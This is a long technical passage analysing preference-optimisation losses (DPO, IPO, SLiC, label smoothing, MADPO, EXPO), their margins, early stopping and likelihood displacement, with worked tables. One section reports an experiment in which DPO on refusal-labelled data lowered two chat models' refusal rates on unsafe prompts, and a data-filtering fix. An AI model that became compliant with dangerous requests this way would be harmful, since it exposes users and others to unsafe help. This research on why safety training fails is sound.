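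This happens because A never loses, so no label limits its probability. If C had beaten A instead, each response would have won once and lost once, and the DPO loss would be lowest when the model did not move from the reference. A single label therefore implies an infinite margin only if the other comparisons do not contradict it, directly or through a cycle. Such contradictions can rarely arise in a dataset like UltraFeedback, because scores put the responses to a prompt in a consistent order and the binarized version keeps only one pair per prompt.

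The experiment confirms the mathematics, but its training run used each of the three comparisons about 54,000 times. *Rethinking DPO* (2025), by contrast, reports training language models for three epochs on UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs, so each pair was used three times.

### How fast the margin grows

An infinite target matters less if the model approaches it slowly. For a unanimous pair, the gradient with respect to the margin has size βσ(−βh), which shrinks as the margin grows. Suppose that plain gradient descent adjusts the margin of one pair directly, with small steps. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over all the steps, which serves as a measure of the training budget. The margin then satisfies:

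βh + exp(βh) − 1 = β²S

Once βh is large, the exponential term dominates, and the margin h is roughly log(β²S) / β. The margin keeps growing, but each tenfold increase in the amount of training, S, adds only about 2.3/β.

| β | Margin at S = 1,000 | Margin at S = 10,000 | Margin at S = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 46 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 44 | 218 |

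At β = 10, a model that starts at 60% refusal reaches only 88% after the longest of these runs. Reaching 99.9% would take a budget of about 10^26. The argument about the optimum is correct, but no developer using a strong penalty and this kind of training would reach that optimum.

If training stops at a fixed budget, β therefore still controls how far the model moves, even for unanimous pairs. It does so less reliably than in the formula for mixed votes, because the margin also depends on the training budget. At the smallest β, the margin starts out low because β also multiplies the gradient, an effect Kruzhilov identified. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit this kind of overfitting. Early stopping acts as a second regularizer, but its strength doesn't appear in the DPO loss.

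The Adam optimizer divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. According to Kruzhilov, this almost completely cancels β's direct effect on step size when β is between 0.01 and 0.2, the usual range. Adam also partly compensates for gradients that shrink during training, which probably helped the policy in the three-response experiment get close to its limit within 18,000 steps.

### Margins in real language models

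Kruzhilov's gradient-descent runs on Qwen3-4B show how much control β keeps in practice. The runs trained the model for six epochs on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The table gives each run's margins on held-out pairs at the epoch where the model best separated those pairs.

| β | Mean margin | Margin at the 95th percentile | β × mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 152 | 708 | 0.38 |
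| 0.01 | 75 | 321 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 29 | 106 | 1.2 |
| 0.075 | 22 | 68 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 32 | 3.7 |

The 120-fold increase in β cut the margin only about 12-fold. If every pair had reached a finite optimum set by a mixed vote, the margin would have fallen 120-fold and the last column would be constant. The smaller drop is roughly what one would expect if training stopped before the margins settled. β clearly still affects the margin, but much less than DPO's formula implies.

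A margin of 152 means that training multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 10^66. Each response is a long text, so many small changes in token probabilities can add up to a margin this large without the model changing its answer that decisively.

The policy can also keep moving after the loss has almost stopped changing. Kruzhilov trained the same model on UltraFeedback with two values of β, setting the learning rate in inverse proportion to β. The figures are averages over four seeds, and the KL divergence is in nats per token.

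| Epoch | Held-out loss, β = 0.01 | KL, β = 0.01 | Held-out loss, β = 0.02 | KL, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.554 | 0.48 | 0.552 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.536 | 0.62 | 0.537 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.522 | 0.71 | 0.525 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.521 | 0.81 | 0.522 | 0.28 |

Between epochs 4 and 6, the loss at β = 0.01 fell by less than 0.001, while the divergence from the reference model rose by 15%. At β = 0.02, the divergence rose by 23%. On AlpacaEval 2, the final model trained with β = 0.02 had a length-adjusted win rate of 62%, against 49% for the one trained with β = 0.01, even though their losses were almost identical.

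Barla and colleagues trained several open models with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured, throughout training, how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of the model it started from. For every model, this win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped substantially. We would expect this drop if margins keep growing past the point where they help, but Barla and colleagues mainly attribute it to DPO treating its reward estimate as exact and so overrating responses that the data barely cover. None of these experiments varied the number of labels per pair, so we cannot tell from them how much of the decline comes from unanimous labels.

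### When to stop

If early stopping partly replaces the penalty in limiting how far the model moves, the developer needs to know when to stop. The obvious signal is the loss on held-out pairs. Suppose a model ranks 70% of these pairs correctly and is equally confident about all of them, so that βh is either +c or −c. The average loss is 0.61 at c = 1 but 1.51 at c = 5, because the incorrectly ranked pairs then have a very high loss. The average is lowest where σ(c) = 0.7, at a c of about 0.85.

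The incorrect held-out pairs thus limit the margin as dissenting votes would. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss gives a typical margin of about 0.85/β, so β again controls the size of the margin, as it does when the vote is mixed.

Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss had a lower win rate than other checkpoints from the same run, and that higher losses often went with better win rates. They conclude that early stopping on this loss does not solve the problem. The win rate would be a better guide, but measuring it requires generating and judging new responses throughout training. How far the model moves would also depend on the judge's preferences.

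### Pooling across similar prompts

The argument so far treats each pair separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a dataset contains 100 similar requests for fasting plans, each labeled once, and in 80 of them the labeler preferred the response with a health warning. If the network cannot tell the requests apart, it has to use one margin for all of them. The loss is lowest when that margin is log(0.8/0.2)/β, or about 1.4/β, just as if 100 people had labeled a single pair and split 80 to 20.

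In practice, this pooling happens through the gradients. Each update follows the average gradient of a batch of pairs, and Kruzhilov notes that the contributions of different pairs can reinforce or cancel each other. Single labels are therefore less dangerous than the two-response calculation suggests, at least early in training. Rho's method depends on such pooling. It trains a reward model on the whole preference dataset, then uses the differences between the model's scores to estimate how strong each preference is.

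Pooling weakens if the network learns to distinguish individual prompts. It can then fit each label separately, including minority labels, and every pair again has an infinite target. This may have happened in one of Kruzhilov's runs, which trained Qwen2.5-3B at β = 0.005 on HH-RLHF, a dataset with relatively noisy labels. The held-out loss was lowest after the second epoch, at 0.634, and had risen to 0.661 by the sixth, while the divergence from the reference rose from 2.7 to 4.1 nats per token. That pattern fits memorization, but it comes from a single seed, and the experiment did not test for memorization directly.

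### Does a reward model protect against this?

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that RLHF with a separate reward model is more robust in practice than DPO, even though it uses the same labels, because the reward model underfits. Fitting unanimous labels exactly would require infinite reward differences, but a trained reward model assigns finite ones, partly because developers regularize it.

Suppose every label favors refusal, but the reward model learns a reward only 3 higher for refusing than for complying. Reinforcement learning then has a finite optimum. If the reference model refuses 60% of the time, the optimal refusal rate is 97% at β = 1 and 67% at β = 10. Longer training brings the policy closer to that optimum but doesn't move the optimum, because the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't use a separate reward model.

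*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), describes a second difference. Reinforcement learning with PPO applies the KL penalty throughout training, whereas DPO enforces it only at the optimal solution. Raheja and Pochhi think this explains why DPO overfits more easily. Their argument is stronger when labels are unanimous, because DPO then has no finite optimum at which the constraint could hold.

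Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues offer reward underfitting as an observation but don't measure it. They prove that a reward function's Bradley-Terry loss equals the DPO loss of its optimal policy, so the two methods fit the labels with the same loss. Their proof that both methods reach the same policy assumes that some finite reward minimizes this loss, and none does when the labels are unanimous. A reward model with enough capacity, trained long enough on such labels, would also develop ever larger score differences, and β would lose its force in the second stage. The protection therefore comes from regularizing the reward model or stopping its training early, rather than from simply having a reward model.

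## How do IPO and other losses limit how far the model moves?

IPO (identity preference optimization) uses the preference probability itself where DPO uses its log-odds, so IPO's target margin stays finite even when one response in a pair is always preferred.

### From log-odds to probabilities

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived IPO from an objective that also covers RLHF and DPO. Write p(y ≻ y′) for the share of people who prefer response y to an alternative y′, and let Ψ be any increasing function of that share. The objective is:

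maximize: average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The policy generates y. The alternative y′ comes from a fixed distribution, μ, usually the one that produced the responses in the dataset.

If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, then Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ subtracts the same constant from every reward, so the objective is equivalent to the usual RLHF objective. IPO sets Ψ to the identity function, so the objective's first term is the policy's win rate, the probability that an annotator prefers its response to one drawn from μ.

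The solution has the same form as before, with the win rate w(y) of each response in place of its reward:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β) / Z

The margin between two responses is the difference between their win rates, divided by β. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no margin can exceed 1/β, however strongly annotators agree.

Suppose there are only two responses, equally common in μ, and a share p of annotators prefers the first. Half the time, the alternative is an identical response, which counts as a tie. The first response's win rate is then 0.25 + 0.5p and the second's is 0.25 + 0.5(1 − p). The difference is p − 0.5, so the best margin is:

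h = (p − 0.5) / β

### The squared loss

A developer could estimate the win rates and use them as rewards in reinforcement learning. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found a loss that avoids this and needs only the labeled comparisons:

IPO loss for one comparison = (h − 1/(2β))²

If annotators choose the first response in a share p of the labels, those labels pull its margin toward 1/(2β) and the rest pull it toward −1/(2β). The squared loss is lowest at the average of these targets, (2p − 1)/(2β) = (p − 0.5)/β, which is the best margin we found above. The loss minimum and the best margin also match for larger sets of responses, provided that μ and the reference model give nonzero probability to the same responses.

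Multiplying the loss by β, expanding the square and dropping the constant gives a simpler version:

−h + βh²

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) used this form in their code for *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. With it, the push on the margin h has size 1 − 2βh. The push starts at 1 for every β, weakens steadily as the margin grows, reaches zero at a margin of 1/(2β), and reverses beyond that point. DPO's push on a unanimous pair also weakens, but it never reaches zero.

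IPO's target also makes the result less sensitive to training length. Under plain gradient descent on a single unanimous pair, with training budget S as in the previous section, the IPO margin is (1 − exp(−2βS)) / (2β). At β = 0.01, it is 50 for budgets of both 1,000 and 100,000, while DPO's margin in the same calculation rose from 4.9 to 218.

When the model ranks a pair incorrectly, the push from IPO's squared loss grows in proportion to the pair's negative margin, whereas DPO's push never exceeds β. A few mislabeled or unusual pairs can therefore dominate an IPO update. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) add in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that IPO's targets can be arbitrarily large when β is small, which may destabilize training.

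### The same β is not equally strict

The table compares the best policies under the two losses, for β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives two responses equal probability.

| Annotators who prefer the response | IPO margin | IPO response rate | DPO margin | DPO response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 73% | 4.1 | 98% |
| 80% | 3.0 | 95% | 13.9 | 99.9999% |
| 99% | 4.9 | 99.26% | 46 | Practically 100% |
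| 100% | 5.0 | 99.33% | Infinite | 100% |

DPO lets the model move further than IPO does at the same β, so an experiment that gives both methods the same β compares a loose setting of DPO with a strict setting of IPO. When a vote is close to even, its log-odds are about 4 × (p − 0.5), so DPO needs a β of about 0.4 to move the model as little as IPO does at 0.1. It needs 0.46 for an 80% vote and 0.94 for a 99% vote. No value of β makes DPO match IPO for a unanimous vote.

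Under IPO, each percentage point of annotator support adds the same amount to the margin, so going from 60% to 61% counts as much as going from 99% to 100%. Under DPO, points near unanimity add far more than points near the middle. If 1% of annotators prefer a dangerous answer to a refusal, persuading that 1% to prefer the refusal barely changes IPO's optimum.

IPO is still vulnerable to small samples. It treats a pair with only one label as unanimous, so at β = 0.1 the target is a margin of 5 in favor of whichever response the annotator chose. In the fasting example, where 60% of people want a health warning, a model that fits each label separately would give the warning either 99.3% or 0.7% of the time. A model that pools many similar requests would give it 73% of the time. IPO limits how far an unrepresentative label can move the model, but at a low β the label can still move it a long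 way.

### Three responses again

In the three-response experiment where DPO always converged to A, A beat both of the others and B beat C. With IPO, the target margin for every comparison is 1/(2β), but the model cannot meet all three targets because the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Minimizing the squared loss gives margins of 1/(3β) for A over B and for B over C, and 2/(3β) for A over C.

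From a reference that gives all three equal probability, the best IPO policy is:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 33% | 32% |
| 1 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 3% | 0.1% |

The training runs of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues fit this pattern. The model trained with IPO stayed near the reference when the penalty was strong and moved toward response A as the penalty weakened. Response C, which lost both its comparisons, kept some probability at every setting.

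### Does the loss change which response wins?

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also report a case where the two losses favor different responses. They used four responses, a reference model that gives each equal probability, a β of 0.1, and the following preferences.

| Share preferring the row to the column | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
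| y₂ | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 38% |
| y₃ | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 44% |
| y₄ | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 69% |

Response y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁, so the three form a cycle. Response y₄ beats each of them by 75% to 25%. In their experiment, IPO favored y₄ and DPO favored y₁. They attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference for y₁ over y₂, which becomes a large number when converted to log-odds.

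That explanation does not fit DPO's optimum, at least if training compares every pair equally often. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* points out that DPO generally has no explicit formula for its optimum, only a condition that the optimum must satisfy. The condition is enough to rank the responses, however. Let sᵢ be the reward that the policy implies for response i, which is β times the log-ratio of its probability to the reference's. At the minimum of the DPO loss:

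average over j of σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = win rate of response i

In other words, the win rate that the policy's implied rewards predict for a response must equal its actual win rate. The left side increases with sᵢ, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher implied reward. The order is y₄, y₁, y₃, y₂, as under IPO. Solving the equations for β = 0.1, I get about 99.98% for y₄ under DPO, compared with 78% under IPO.

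Averaging the log-odds directly gives the 99% preference even more influence, and y₄ still comes first, at 0.82 compared with 0.60 for y₁. The reported preference for y₁ must therefore come from something other than the loss's optimum, such as uneven sampling of pairs or unfinished training.

Uneven sampling can change which response wins, as the analysis in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) suggests. Suppose 70% of the sampled responses are y₂ and each of the others makes up 10%. Then y₁ has a win rate of 79%, because it nearly always beats y₂, while y₄ has 73%. DPO and IPO now both favor y₁. As long as both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the two losses rank the responses' gains over the reference in the same order, but the sizes of those gains depend on the loss. If the reference gives some responses much higher probability than others,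 the size of the gains can still decide which response ends up more common.

Calandriello and colleagues studied a version of IPO that replaces the fixed distribution μ with the policy's own current responses. If the policy shifted toward y₁, its responses would be compared more often with y₁, which loses to both y₃ and y₄. They prove that this version settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no other policy can do better against the current one once the KL penalty is included. When β is small, the equilibrium policy mostly gives y₄.

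### Where other losses stop

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) places DPO and IPO in a larger family of losses. Training a reward model is a classification problem, in which the model predicts which response an annotator chose. Statisticians have designed many losses for classification, and each becomes a preference optimization loss if βh replaces the classifier's score.

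SLiC, another method for training on comparisons, uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βh), where h is the margin. Its gradient with respect to h is constant until the margin reaches 1/β and zero after that, so it stops widening the margin of a unanimous pair at 1/β. Unlike the squared loss, the hinge loss does not pull the margin back if updates on other pairs increase it beyond 1/β.

The hinge loss also discards the strength of a preference. The margin that minimizes the expected loss is 1/β whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer a response. The loss sets a firm limit, but when opinion is divided, it is the least proportionate of the common losses.

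Label smoothing keeps DPO's logistic loss but treats each label as slightly uncertain. With a smoothing level of ε, the loss for one comparison is:

−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh)

Label smoothing has the same effect as adding a few opposing votes to every pair. If the real votes are unanimous, the margin h stops growing at log((1 − ε)/ε) / β, where ε is the smoothing rate. The table gives the value of βh that minimizes each loss, using IPO's convention for β in the squared loss.

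| Vote | Logistic (DPO) | Logistic, ε = 0.1 | Squared (IPO) | Hinge (SLiC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 100% | Infinite | 2.2 | 0.50 | 1 or more |

Label smoothing gives a finite limit, but it can be loose. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is a margin of 22, which multiplies the odds by more than three billion. Matching IPO's limit at the same β would require an ε of about 0.38, which assumes that 38% of labels are wrong. Smoothing is more useful with a strong penalty. At β = 1 and ε = 0.1, a model that refuses 60% of dangerous requests would move to 93% if every label favored refusal.

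Tang and colleagues also consider the exponential loss and the Savage loss, which have no finite target for unanimous pairs either. They argue that such losses still behave reasonably in practice because people's preferences are almost never unanimous. Unanimity is rare in populations, but it is much more common in datasets with one label per pair.

Hu and colleagues show that, with one label per prompt, DPO variants that keep the logistic loss but replace the KL divergence with another f-divergence also have optima that do not depend on the reference model.

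### Adapting the margin to each pair

With one label per pair, IPO has the same target however strong the preference is. Rho argues that this exaggerates weak preferences and holds back strong ones. The criticism applies when the model fits each label separately, but when it pools labels across similar pairs, IPO's target reflects the strength of the preference.

One alternative is to adjust β during training. Rho describes a method called β-DPO, which raises β for batches whose average margin is already high and lowers it for batches whose average is low:

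β for the batch = β × (1 + m × (average margin − threshold))

The factor m is between 0 and 1. If m is 0.5 and a batch's average margin is 3 below the threshold, the formula gives −0.5β. A negative β reverses the direction of training, so the model learns to favor the rejected responses. Every pair in a batch also gets the same β, even if some preferences are much clearer than others.

Rho's own method, MADPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight based on the reward model's estimate of the reward difference, d. The weight is meant to change the target for βh from d to c × d, where c is above 1 for weak preferences and below 1 for strong ones. Weak preferences then move the model more than under DPO, and strong ones move it less.

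MADPO multiplies each pair's loss by a positive weight, which changes how fast training lowers that loss but not where its minimum is. A pair whose labels all agree therefore still has no finite target margin. Like DPO, MADPO depends on mixed labels, pooling or early stopping to keep margins finite.

The weights also reduce strong preferences less than intended, because MADPO resets the weight to 1 when a label strongly contradicts the reward model. Without the reset, the weight could become enormous, but these labels are the ones that hold the margin down. If d is 3, which is above the threshold for a strong preference, and c is 0.5, the intended target for βh is 1.5. With the reset, the target is about 2.85, only slightly below DPO's target of 3.

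Rho's experiments fit this calculation. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and measured each version's net win rate (wins minus losses) against the untrained model. DPO scored 42% to 45%, depending on how randomly the models sampled text. Strengthening only the weak preferences raised this to 80% to 83%, while reducing only the strong ones gave 48% to 52%. Most of MADPO's advantage therefore came from moving the model further on weak preferences rather than from restraining it.

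### Comparisons on language models

Formulas for the optimum only partly predict how trained models behave. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* proves that early stopping, weight decay and similar constraints break the exact link between these losses and the KL-penalized objective. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the differences between the losses persist in practice, and their results conflict.

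Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) give the clearest evidence for the squared loss in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and a Gemini model compared its summaries with those of the reference model. Quality peaked at about 2,000 steps with both losses, then collapsed with the logistic loss but stayed roughly stable with the squared loss.

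At the end of training, the average margin was about 73 with the logistic loss and 4.7 with the squared loss. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature, or how sharply a loss rises on either side of its minimum. If the loss is nearly flat, a model can have almost the lowest possible loss and still be far from the best policy. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the logistic loss flattens exponentially as margins grow. They measured a curvature of 2.0 for the squared loss and 0.0007 for the logistic loss.

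They tried three values of β for each loss and used the best for DPO, 0.1, so a careless setting doesn't fully explain its collapse. But the highest value they tried was 1, and the squared loss in their main comparison used a β equivalent to 0.25 in IPO's convention. When preferences are split almost evenly, that is about as strict as DPO at a β of 1. The experiment shows that IPO is more stable over long training, but a developer who stopped DPO at 2,000 steps would have avoided most of the harm.

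Calandriello and colleagues also found that IPO did better when the model generates new responses throughout training and a preference model judges them. They tuned β and the stopping point for each method, then trained each with three random seeds. PaLM 2, acting as judge, preferred IPO's summaries to DPO's 61% of the time, and to SLiC's also 61% of the time. The preference model supplied probabilities rather than single labels, so unanimous labels cannot fully explain this result. When they varied β, IPO and DPO performed similarly at small values, but IPO's score fell much faster at large ones, as the difference in strictness would lead us to expect.

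Tang and colleagues found little difference in quality between losses once they had tuned β. They trained summarization models with six losses and values of β from 0.01 to 100, and measured quality with a larger preference model. For every loss, quality first rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference. The peaks were about equally high and occurred at similar KL divergences. The squared losses peaked at a β of about 1, or 0.5 in IPO's convention, and the others at about 10. In a separate comparison judged by PaLM 2, the losses were again roughly equal, and choosing a suitable β mattered more than choosing the loss.

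Two other studies favor DPO. In Rho's summarization experiment, IPO did worst of the four methods. MADPO's net win rate was 65% to 68% against IPO, but 31% to 35% against DPO. Rho attributes this to IPO's rigid regularization. However, the experiment included a β of 0.01, which gives IPO a target margin of 50, so IPO is unlikely to have done worst because it stayed too close to the reference. A more plausible explanation is that IPO sets the same target for every preference pair. The experiment also tested no β above 0.1, so it left out the range where Tang and colleagues found IPO at its best.

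Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. The length-adjusted win rate was 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO. They used a β of 0.05 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO, both tuned in an earlier study.

In these experiments, IPO reliably keeps margins smaller and makes long training safer, but it does not reliably produce better answers than a well-tuned DPO run that is stopped in time. Most of the evidence for IPO comes from summarization with models under a billion parameters.

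### When the reference is already good

All the losses described so far depend on the policy only through the margin, which measures movement from the reference. Hu and colleagues prove that such losses cannot improve a model where it is poor without also changing it where it is already ideal.

In the fasting example, no single β could match a 60% vote from two different references. A single β also can't match that vote on two prompts if the reference gives the warning 60% of the time on one and 1% of the time on the other. A margin of 5 raises the warning rate on the second prompt to 60%, but it also raises the rate on the first to 99.6%. DPO, IPO and SLiC all have this problem because each gives both prompts the same margin, and changing the loss only changes the size of that margin.

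Hu and colleagues propose a family of losses called EXPO, for explicit preference optimization, which compare the policy with the vote directly. One version computes the policy's preference for a response as its probability divided by the combined probability of both responses. A squared loss then pulls this share toward a weighted average:

target share = (1 − λ) × vote + λ × reference model's share

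The weight λ runs from 0 to 1, and larger values keep the model closer to the reference. At λ = 0.1, the poor prompt moves from 1% to 54%, and the good prompt stays at 60%. If the vote were unanimous, the targets would be 90% for the poor prompt and 96% for the good one. EXPO can approach the vote without overshooting it because it averages probabilities, whereas DPO and IPO multiply the reference's odds.

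Another version of EXPO penalizes the KL divergence from the reference to the policy, the reverse of the usual direction. With only two responses, its optimum is also a weighted average of the vote and the reference. Hu and colleagues tested this version on three responses with true proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%. With a very weak penalty, it recovered those proportions, while DPO and IPO gave the most popular response every time.

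Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the model should reproduce the annotators' vote. If a model initially refuses a dangerous request 60% of the time, EXPO at λ = 0.1 would leave it complying 4% of the time, even if every annotator wanted it to refuse.

EXPO compares raw probabilities, which causes another problem with real text because longer responses are usually less probable, whatever opinion they express. EXPO would treat that difference as a departure from the vote and try to correct it. DPO and IPO largely avoid this problem because they compare each response's probability with its probability under the reference model.

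On AlpacaEval 2, the averaging version of EXPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.3%, higher than DPO or IPO. Without the adjustment, it matched DPO at 14.6%. Hu and colleagues also found that EXPO's responses were slightly more varied than DPO's on a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. These results suggest that EXPO is a workable alternative, but they do not test its main intended advantage on a language model, because neither benchmark separates prompts where the reference model was already good from those where it was poor.

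## Does the loss hold the whole model near the reference, or only the trained pairs?

DPO, IPO and most of their relatives constrain only the trained pairs, because their losses depend on the margin, which compares the two responses in a pair. If training cuts the preferred response to a tenth of its old probability and the rejected one to a thousandth, the margin rises by 4.6 even though both responses have become less likely. The lost probability moves to other responses, which can include ones that no annotator has rated.

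### One loss, many policies

Suppose a model can answer a dangerous request with a polite refusal, a curt refusal or compliance. In the dataset's only comparison, the annotator preferred the polite refusal to the curt one. The reference model gives the two refusals equal probability. At β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5, so the polite refusal should become about 148 times as common as the curt one.

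| Policy | Polite refusal | Curt refusal | Compliance | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0 |
| A | 59.6% | 0.4% | 40% | 0.39 |
| B | 9.9% | 0.07% | 90% | 0.62 |
| C | 0.1% | 0.0007% | 99.9% | 0.91 |

Policies A, B and C all have an IPO loss of zero, but a KL penalty computed on each policy's own responses would differ between them.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix to the IPO paper. In their example, the reference gives three responses equal probability, but the data include only two of them. Any policy with the right probability ratio between those two minimizes the loss, whatever probability it gives the third, so there are infinitely many solutions. Their proof that the solution is unique assumes that the data can contain every response the reference can give, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* relies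 on a similar condition. A real dataset contains only a handful of the possible responses to each prompt. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which the reference never produces the third response and a policy can minimize the IPO loss while being infinitely far from the reference in KL divergence.

The loss permits policy C, but that doesn't explain why training would end up there. If each response had its own adjustable score, a gradient step on this pair would raise the polite refusal's score, lower the curt refusal's and leave compliance's unchanged, so the polite refusal would always gain probability. But a language model produces every response with the same weights, so a step on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses outside it.

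### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier researchers had blamed drops in the preferred answer's probability on limited model capacity, interactions between many examples or tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning that comes first. Razin and colleagues removed most of these possible causes by training with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over runs on ten different prompts.

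| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Mainly Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah, variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No, Never |

The displacement was benign when the two words had opposite meanings, and often catastrophic when they had similar ones. The same pattern appeared in base models without fine-tuning and in models trained with IPO.

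Similarity matters because of how a model picks a word. The model computes an internal vector from the prompt, and each word's score is the dot product of that vector with the word's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" shifts the internal vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", and the subtraction removes whatever the two have in common.

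Suppose each word has two coordinates, one for how negative it is and one for how ordinary it is as an answer. No is (2, 1), Never is (3, −1) and Yes is (−2, 1), so No minus Never is (−1, 2). Adding this difference to the model's internal vector changes the score of No by 0, Never by −5 and Yes by +4. A model that started with 90% No, 5% Never and 5% Yes would end with about 25% No and 75% Yes. The margin of No over Never has risen by 5, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually gives the opposite answer.

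For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H₊ and H₋ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses:

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. The derivation treats the internal vectors as freely adjustable, which they are not in a real model, so its prediction was tested on two preference datasets by training models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. On UltraFeedback, the higher a subset's score, the further the probability of its preferred responses fell, for every model. In the lowest-scoring subsets, the preferred responses became more probable. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict these drops.

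### Training a model to refuse

In the paper's most important experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more often. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, they sampled two responses from the model itself, and a judge model labeled each as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a general-purpose reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. They then trained each model on its own dataset with DPO.

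| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drop on held-out prompts was similar. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety does not explain the result.

The models already refused most of the time, so both samples were refusals for over 70% of prompts. Most labels therefore showed only which of two refusals a reward model scored higher, and a minority compared a refusal with a compliant response. The labels never favored compliance over refusal, but the models still learned to comply. A developer who checked only whether the labels were consistent about safety would have found no problem.

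Reducing refusals from 74.4% to 33.4% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.37 nats, whereas Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 to 10 nats in their style experiments. Even a true KL limit would have allowed this drop unless the limit was very tight.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length because the raw score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate, which training on the full dataset had lowered. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again. The filter mostly removed pairs in which both responses were refusals or neither was. Training on only one of these two kinds of pair caused the same drop as the full dataset.

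Adding a supervised term to the loss to directly raise the probability of the preferred response also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less than filtering did. DPO on human-labeled responses from various other models caused no displacement. These results suggest that displacement depends at least as much on the choice of pairs as on the loss, though they come from two small models and one set of unsafe prompts.

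### Later explanations and repairs

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes another mechanism, a "squeezing effect" in which lowering the probability of a rejected response also suppresses many alternatives and concentrates probability on whatever the model was already most confident about. The effect follows from the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities, so it doesn't depend on a particular network design. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead points to DPO's implied rewards, which training does not normalize over responses outside the data.

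One repair, proposed in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), adds a penalty involving the reference model's most likely response, which ordinary DPO leaves out of the loss. In the refusal example, this would help only if that response were the one gaining probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) searches for small weight changes that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, so widening the margin between them is not enough.

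*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against filtering out difficult pairs because doing so wastes information. It proposes MixDPO, which keeps these pairs and orders training as a curriculum. On UltraFeedback, MixDPO did better than two methods that add a term to protect the preferred response. This result is a reason not to filter general chat data, where displacement may often be harmless. It is weaker evidence against filtering refusal data, where most of the discarded pairs did not compare refusing with complying.

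### Coverage

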